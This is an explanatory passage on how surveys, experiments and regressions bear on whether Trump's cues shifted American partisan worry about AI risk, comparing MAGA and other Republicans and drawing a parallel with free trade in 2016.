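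Researchers have used both survey experiments and statistical studies to examine attitudes to AI. But no experiment published by autumn 2026 seems to have told a randomly chosen group where Trump stands on AI and then asked how dangerous they think it is. The evidence that people take cues from leaders on AI therefore rests partly on experiments about other issues.

### How an experiment isolates a leader cue

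A pollster could split respondents at random into three groups. The first reads that Trump opposes a pause in AI development, the second reads that a leading Democrat opposes it, and the third reads about the pause with no politician named. Random assignment should make the groups alike in age, trust, use of AI and everything else. If their answers differ by more than the margin of error, the politician's name very probably caused the difference.

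Suppose 50% of Republicans support a pause when they read no name, but only 40% do when they read that Trump opposes it. Among Democrats, support rises from 60% with no name to 65% with Trump's. The party gap grows from 10 points to 25, with 10 points of the growth coming from Republicans following Trump and 5 from Democrats reacting against him. The pollster can separate these two effects only by including a group that reads no name.

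*Affect or Ideology*, a political science conference paper, used a similar design for three bills. Respondents read that Republicans, Democrats or a non-partisan group had taken a position. Some pairings went against a party's usual views, such as Republicans backing a higher minimum wage, which helps to separate party loyalty from ideology. This approach would suit AI because Trump could plausibly be on either side. In May 2026 the White House was considering stronger oversight of AI models, and in September Trump called the danger a hoax.

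The experiment may miss some of Trump's influence because some respondents already know his position. In mid-September, 42% of Republicans said he put innovation before safety. Any of them who had already adopted his view would give the same answer with or without his name.

Sample size is another difficulty. MAGA supporters are about 23% of adults, so a sample of 2,000 includes about 460. Splitting them between two versions of a question leaves 230 in each group, and the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±9 points. Reducing that to ±5 would take nearly 1,540 MAGA supporters, or about 6,700 adults unless the pollster recruited extra MAGA supporters.

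### Political messages about AI with nobody's name on them

The largest relevant experiment tested arguments about AI without naming a real politician. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned respondents to read an optimistic political statement about AI and automation, a pessimistic one, a balanced one or none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

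The table shows the change in each answer, in percentage points, compared with people who read no statement.

| Answer | Optimistic statement | Balanced statement | Pessimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3 | +2.9 | not given |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement shifted answers to that question about two and a half times as much as the optimistic one. If statements by real politicians have similar effects, warning voters about AI is easier than reassuring them, which would put Trump at a disadvantage. But the statements were about the economy, and a message about extinction might work differently.

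People who already liked the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who disliked it reacted more to the optimistic one, so the messages brought opinions closer together. A cue from a political leader should instead push that leader's supporters and opponents apart. The results were similar in all three countries, but they don't show how Americans would have reacted if Trump had made the optimistic statement.

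The statements also did little to make people act. Among people who read no statement, 45% were willing to sign a petition on the subject, and the optimistic and balanced statements lowered this by about 3 points. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed one. Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians may hesitate to campaign on AI because it doesn't mobilise people.

Other researchers expect politicians to have an easier time dividing people over AI. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They sorted respondents by their beliefs about who wins and who loses from AI, and found that a significant portion saw it as a threat. According to Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, these beliefs tend to follow existing political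 divisions, which politicians could exploit. This survey and the Battiston experiment can both be right if arguments alone bring people together but party labels divide them. Testing that would mean repeating the Battiston experiment with some statements attributed to Trump or to a Democrat.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) is a registered experiment due to finish on 1 November 2026. It asks some participants to think about their economic group and others about their cultural group, then asks all of them about AI policy and has them divide $100 between four organisations. It names no politician, so it won't test Trump's influence, and it will have only 600 to 800 participants, but it could show whether cultural identity changes how people respond to AI.

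### Trump's endorsement on other issues

The evidence that Trump's name changes opinions is stronger on other subjects, but it applies only indirectly to AI. In an online experiment for POLITICO in October 2025, Public First described two hypothetical laws to 2,051 adults and varied who supported or opposed them.

WJBC, an Illinois radio station, reports that Republican voters would accept a $27 tax rise for a measure that Republican lawmakers endorsed but Trump did not. *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025), from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that Trump's endorsement had more than double the effect of the lawmakers'. The typical MAGA voter would back a law that raised their taxes if Trump and Republicans endorsed it, but reject one that cut their taxes if Trump and Republicans opposed it.

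Harris voters reacted against Trump. They would accept a tax rise of $61 a month for a law that Democrats backed, but would support one that Trump backed only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. This $94 gap combines loyalty to Democrats and reaction against Trump, and the size of each depends on what Harris voters would accept for a law nobody had endorsed. If they would accept a $14 rise, the two effects are equal, at $47 each. If they would accept no rise, loyalty is nearly twice as strong as reaction.

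Those laws were invented, so respondents had no earlier opinion to give up. Most people already have some view of AI, but *Preempting polarization* cites research in which people turned against a position they had previously supported once it became politicised. People who already have a view may therefore still follow a cue.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* reports an experiment in which respondents were less likely to follow Trump away from their party's traditional position on issues they considered personally important. When his position matched the party's, caring about the issue made them follow him more.

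Trump's position on AI is hard to classify this way. Opposing regulation is a traditional Republican position, but telling conservatives not to worry about a new technology isn't, because they were the more wary group in the years up to 2024. By that reasoning, Republicans who care most about AI should follow him on regulation but resist his reassurances about its dangers. YouGov's finding that conservatives were as worried about extinction in 2026 as in 2023 fits the prediction about danger. POLITICO's April poll doesn't fit the prediction about regulation very well, since only 13% of Trump voters wanted the government to stay out of regulating AI, though the poll didn't single out those who cared most.

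In 2025, 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). Such disagreement among Republican leaders may not weaken Trump's influence. Research summarised by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2020) suggests that party members follow their leader even on policies outside the party's mainstream. In that research, opposition from Republicans in Congress didn't weaken a leader's influence over Republican respondents. Senators who said in September 2026 that AI danger was not a hoax may therefore have made little difference to Trump's most loyal supporters.

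Suspicion about a leader's motives seems to matter more. In three experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party much less when they also read that lobbyists and donors had shaped its position. MAGA voters who thought David Sacks was too friendly to the technology companies had a reason to discount the administration's position on AI. But in September, the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown and Trump opposed them, which could have made him look more independent of the industry.

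### What a regression adds

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a regression study of American attitudes to AI, found that party hardly mattered. It used a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults from an online panel that resembled the population but wasn't a probability sample. Respondents said how worried they were about eight possible outcomes, including scams, false information spread through realistic photos and audio clips to influence an election, robots caring for the elderly, and robots becoming conscious. The researchers averaged the answers into a concern score from 1 to 7.

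A regression estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with a higher or lower score when the others in the calculation stay the same. The table shows some of the results. The figures for Republicans and Democrats compare them with people who named neither party.

| Characteristic | Change in concern score | Change in support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has used a tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 |
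| One step more trust in science | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Woman | +0.27 | −0.36 |
| One step more religious | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| One step more education | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Republican | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Democrat | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Both party figures for concern have a margin of error of about ±0.18, so neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Sex was the only demographic characteristic that predicted all four outcomes the researchers measured.

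MAGA supporters told Fox News that they feared losing control to AI, and religion may be part of the reason. In one study, the most religious respondents scored 0.48 higher than the least religious on a seven-step scale of concern, a bigger difference than the one between men and women. But they were no less supportive of developing AI. Religion might help explain how some MAGA supporters can both fear and like AI, although the study didn't identify MAGA supporters.

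The lack of a party gap is surprising because three months later Pew found Republicans 9 points more concerned than Democrats. The two surveys asked different questions and recruited people differently, which may explain some of the difference. Palm and colleagues also held constant whether people thought Silicon Valley should have the freedom to innovate. If party influences that opinion and the opinion influences worry, holding it constant removes part of the effect of party. Similarly, if a leader cue affected Republicans' worry by making them trust AI companies, comparing only people with equal trust in those companies would remove part of the cue's effect.

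### How a gap can shrink or grow

An invented example shows what adjustment does. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans use AI, and that people who use it worry less. The table gives the percentage worried in each group, first if party makes no difference among people with the same AI habits, then if it does.

| Case | Group | Users worried | Non-users worried | Whole party worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
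| Gap shrinks | Democrats | 40% | 70% | 52% |
| Gap shrinks | Republicans | 40% | 70% | 61% |
| Gap grows | Democrats | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Gap grows | Republicans | 40% | 70% | 61% |

In the first case, Republicans look 9 points more worried only because fewer of them use AI. Comparing users with users and non-users with non-users makes the gap disappear. In the second case, the parties look almost equal, at 62% and 61%, but Democrats are 10 points more worried than Republicans with the same AI habits. Similar overall figures therefore don't rule out a difference between the parties.

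Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, but the gap disappears and then reverses after adjusting for differences in education and jobs. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) used Gallup's panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. The paper's first version put the figures for late 2025 at 27.8% and 22.5%. The gap was no longer statistically significant once Bloom and Makridis held education constant, and Republicans used AI more once they also accounted for occupation and industry. Democrats work more often in jobs where AI is useful, so the raw gap is weak evidence that they like AI more. The study covers only workers, which may explain why its raw figures differ from the Annenberg surveys of all adults, which found the parties using AI about equally.

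Workers' views of how likely they were to lose a job to AI did not follow that pattern. Bloom and Makridis found no clear difference between the parties through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026. In their abstract, they call this the one dimension that "resists this compositional explanation". Workers don't change occupation fast enough to open such a gap in a few months, so some probably changed their minds. The gap is still much smaller than the 18-point one Annenberg found at about the same time when it asked employed people whether they were worried about losing their job or hours. People can agree on how likely a loss is and still differ on how much it worries them.

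In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, and that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured strict government regulation of AI. After the researchers controlled for race, education, sex, income, ideology and age, party had no significant effect on support for regulation.

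That result is weaker evidence against a political divide than it seems. Most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so holding ideology constant removes much of the difference between the parties. In Pew's surveys, the changes since 2023 were among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, while the views of moderates in both parties hardly changed. A regression that controls for ideology would attribute those changes to ideology and leave little for party to explain.

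### Earlier studies of voters and officials

Before chatbots were widely used, age predicted attitudes to AI better than party did. For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 adults through YouGov in June 2018. They asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage problems such as surveillance, biased hiring and catastrophic failures. Among people over 73, 85% said managing them was very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. People with computer science or engineering degrees rated it less important.

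Zhang and Dafoe also found that trust in the organisations developing and managing AI didn't predict whether people supported developing it. This counts against the trust explanation, although the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted governments and companies saw less risk. Zhang and Dafoe asked about support and Bullock and colleagues about risk, and someone can support AI development and still think it risky. The link between trust and views of AI may also have strengthened after 2018, when few people had used a chatbot or knew the names of AI companies.

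Research on state legislatures suggests how the divide could have opened. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI in late 2021 and early 2022, and 129 offices responded. The survey found broad support for AI policy in both parties, including for some kinds of regulation. With a response rate of about 2%, however, it may have attracted legislators with an unusual interest in AI. The researchers also studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, and concluded that cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already disagreed.

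In surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, Democrats supported regulating AI more consistently than Republicans, but a majority of Republicans had come to support it by the second survey. Pew recorded a sharp rise in concern among voters of both parties over roughly the same period, so the arrival of ChatGPT probably influenced Republican officials as well as voters.

These studies support the idea that older party disputes have carried over to AI, but the dispute over state and federal power hardly shows up among voters. Republicans have often preferred state governments to the federal government, yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 15% of each party wanted the states to take the lead on regulating AI. Democrats were more likely to choose the federal government (57% to 48%), and Republicans were more likely to be unsure.

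### Who takes the MAGA label

Differences in the share of men and women can also create a gap in worry about AI between MAGA and other Republicans. In March 2025, YouGov found that 67% of Republican men and 54% of Republican women identified as MAGA. If half of Republicans are women, about 55% of the MAGA group are men, compared with 42% of other Republicans. Since women are more worried about AI, that difference alone should make MAGA Republicans look somewhat less worried.

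The effect of gender is probably small. Even if Republican women were 20 points less likely than Republican men to view AI favourably, the 14-point difference in the share of men would produce a gap of only about 3 points. The April 2026 Fox News poll implied a gap of about 12 points. Age and education should narrow the gap, because MAGA Republicans are older and less likely to have degrees.

Ideology could account for more. According to YouGov, 73% of very conservative Republicans identified as MAGA in the first months of Trump's second term. A regression that included ideology and MAGA support could separate their effects, but it would need far more Republicans than a normal poll contains, because so many are both very conservative and MAGA supporters.

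### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts about worry over AI during Trump's second term. "Held" means polls have found the predicted pattern, which doesn't prove the explanation is correct. "Failed" means polls have found something at least partly different from the prediction, and "untested" means no published results show the relevant group clearly enough.

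| Explanation | Democrats | Independents | MAGA Republicans | Non-MAGA Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters follow Trump | No change (failed) | Little change (untested) | Worry falls most (untested) | Worry falls less (untested) |
| Opponents react against Trump | Worry rises (held) | Worry rises among those who dislike him (untested) | No change (untested) | Worry rises among those who dislike him (untested) |
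| Trust in those in charge | Worry rises where trust falls (failed among moderates) | As worried as the opposition party (held, roughly) | Least worried about every danger (failed on losing control) | Worry falls less than among MAGA Republicans (untested) |
| People change groups | Worry rises only as worried people join (failed as the main cause) | Worry changes as people leave or join parties (untested) | Worry falls as lukewarm supporters drop the label (untested) | Former MAGA supporters bring their views with them (untested) |
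| Older party positions | Worry rises most on inequality, the environment and weak regulation (held on the first two) | Between the parties on those subjects (held) | Little worry on those subjects (untested) | Slightly more worry than among MAGA Republicans (untested) |

Most of the untested predictions concern the two Republican groups. Polls have usually reported MAGA and non-MAGA views at a single point in time, but leader cues and changes in who belongs to each group both involve change over time. An experiment could test for a leader cue without earlier polls. If Trump's name changed the answers of MAGA Republicans but hardly affected other Republicans, that would be strong evidence for one.

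Democrats are a harder case, because three explanations predict that they should worry more. The best way to separate the explanations is to compare types of worry. Reaction against Trump should raise worry most about extinction, older party positions should raise it most about inequality and the environment, and distrust of the government should raise it most about dangers that people expect regulators to prevent. ABC's October poll found wide party gaps on both extinction and inequality, so neither of the first two explanations can be ruled out.

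The explanations can also depend on each other. Trump's embrace of AI may have made conservatives trust AI companies, and Democrats may react against him more strongly on subjects they already cared about. Evidence for one explanation would not rule out the others.

### Free trade in 2016 as a comparison

Republican voters have changed their minds quickly under Trump before. According to LSE, they "rapidly soured on free trade" during the 2016 campaign, after years of supporting it, as he attacked trade agreements. They also moved towards his position on AI.

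Trump made trade central to his 2016 campaign, and opinion changed while he was campaigning, but the whole fall in Republican concern about AI that Pew measured came before his loudest message on the subject, the hoax posts, and part of it came before he was re-elected. If AI had followed the same pattern as trade, the largest shift among Republicans should have come during or soon after a prominent campaign about AI. The best candidate for such a campaign is Trump's early support for AI in 2025, since Republican concern fell 5 points between August 2024 and June 2025, but he emphasized AI much less than he had emphasized trade in 2016.

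Trade is an imperfect comparison for other reasons. Few voters deal directly with a trade agreement, but many use AI and can judge it partly for themselves. Trump's message also differed. In 2016 he told his supporters that a policy they had accepted was hurting them, whereas in 2026 he told them that a danger they believed in was imaginary. In the Battiston experiment, a pessimistic message changed more minds than an optimistic one. Trump's influence on views of trade may therefore overstate his influence on views of AI.

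A cue to Republicans also explains only half of the change in concern about AI. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose among Democrats by as much as it fell among Republicans. For Trump to have caused both changes, Democrats would have to have reacted against him about as strongly as his own voters followed him. The POLITICO experiment shows that Harris voters react against his endorsement of laws, but it doesn't show whether his support for a technology makes them more afraid of it.
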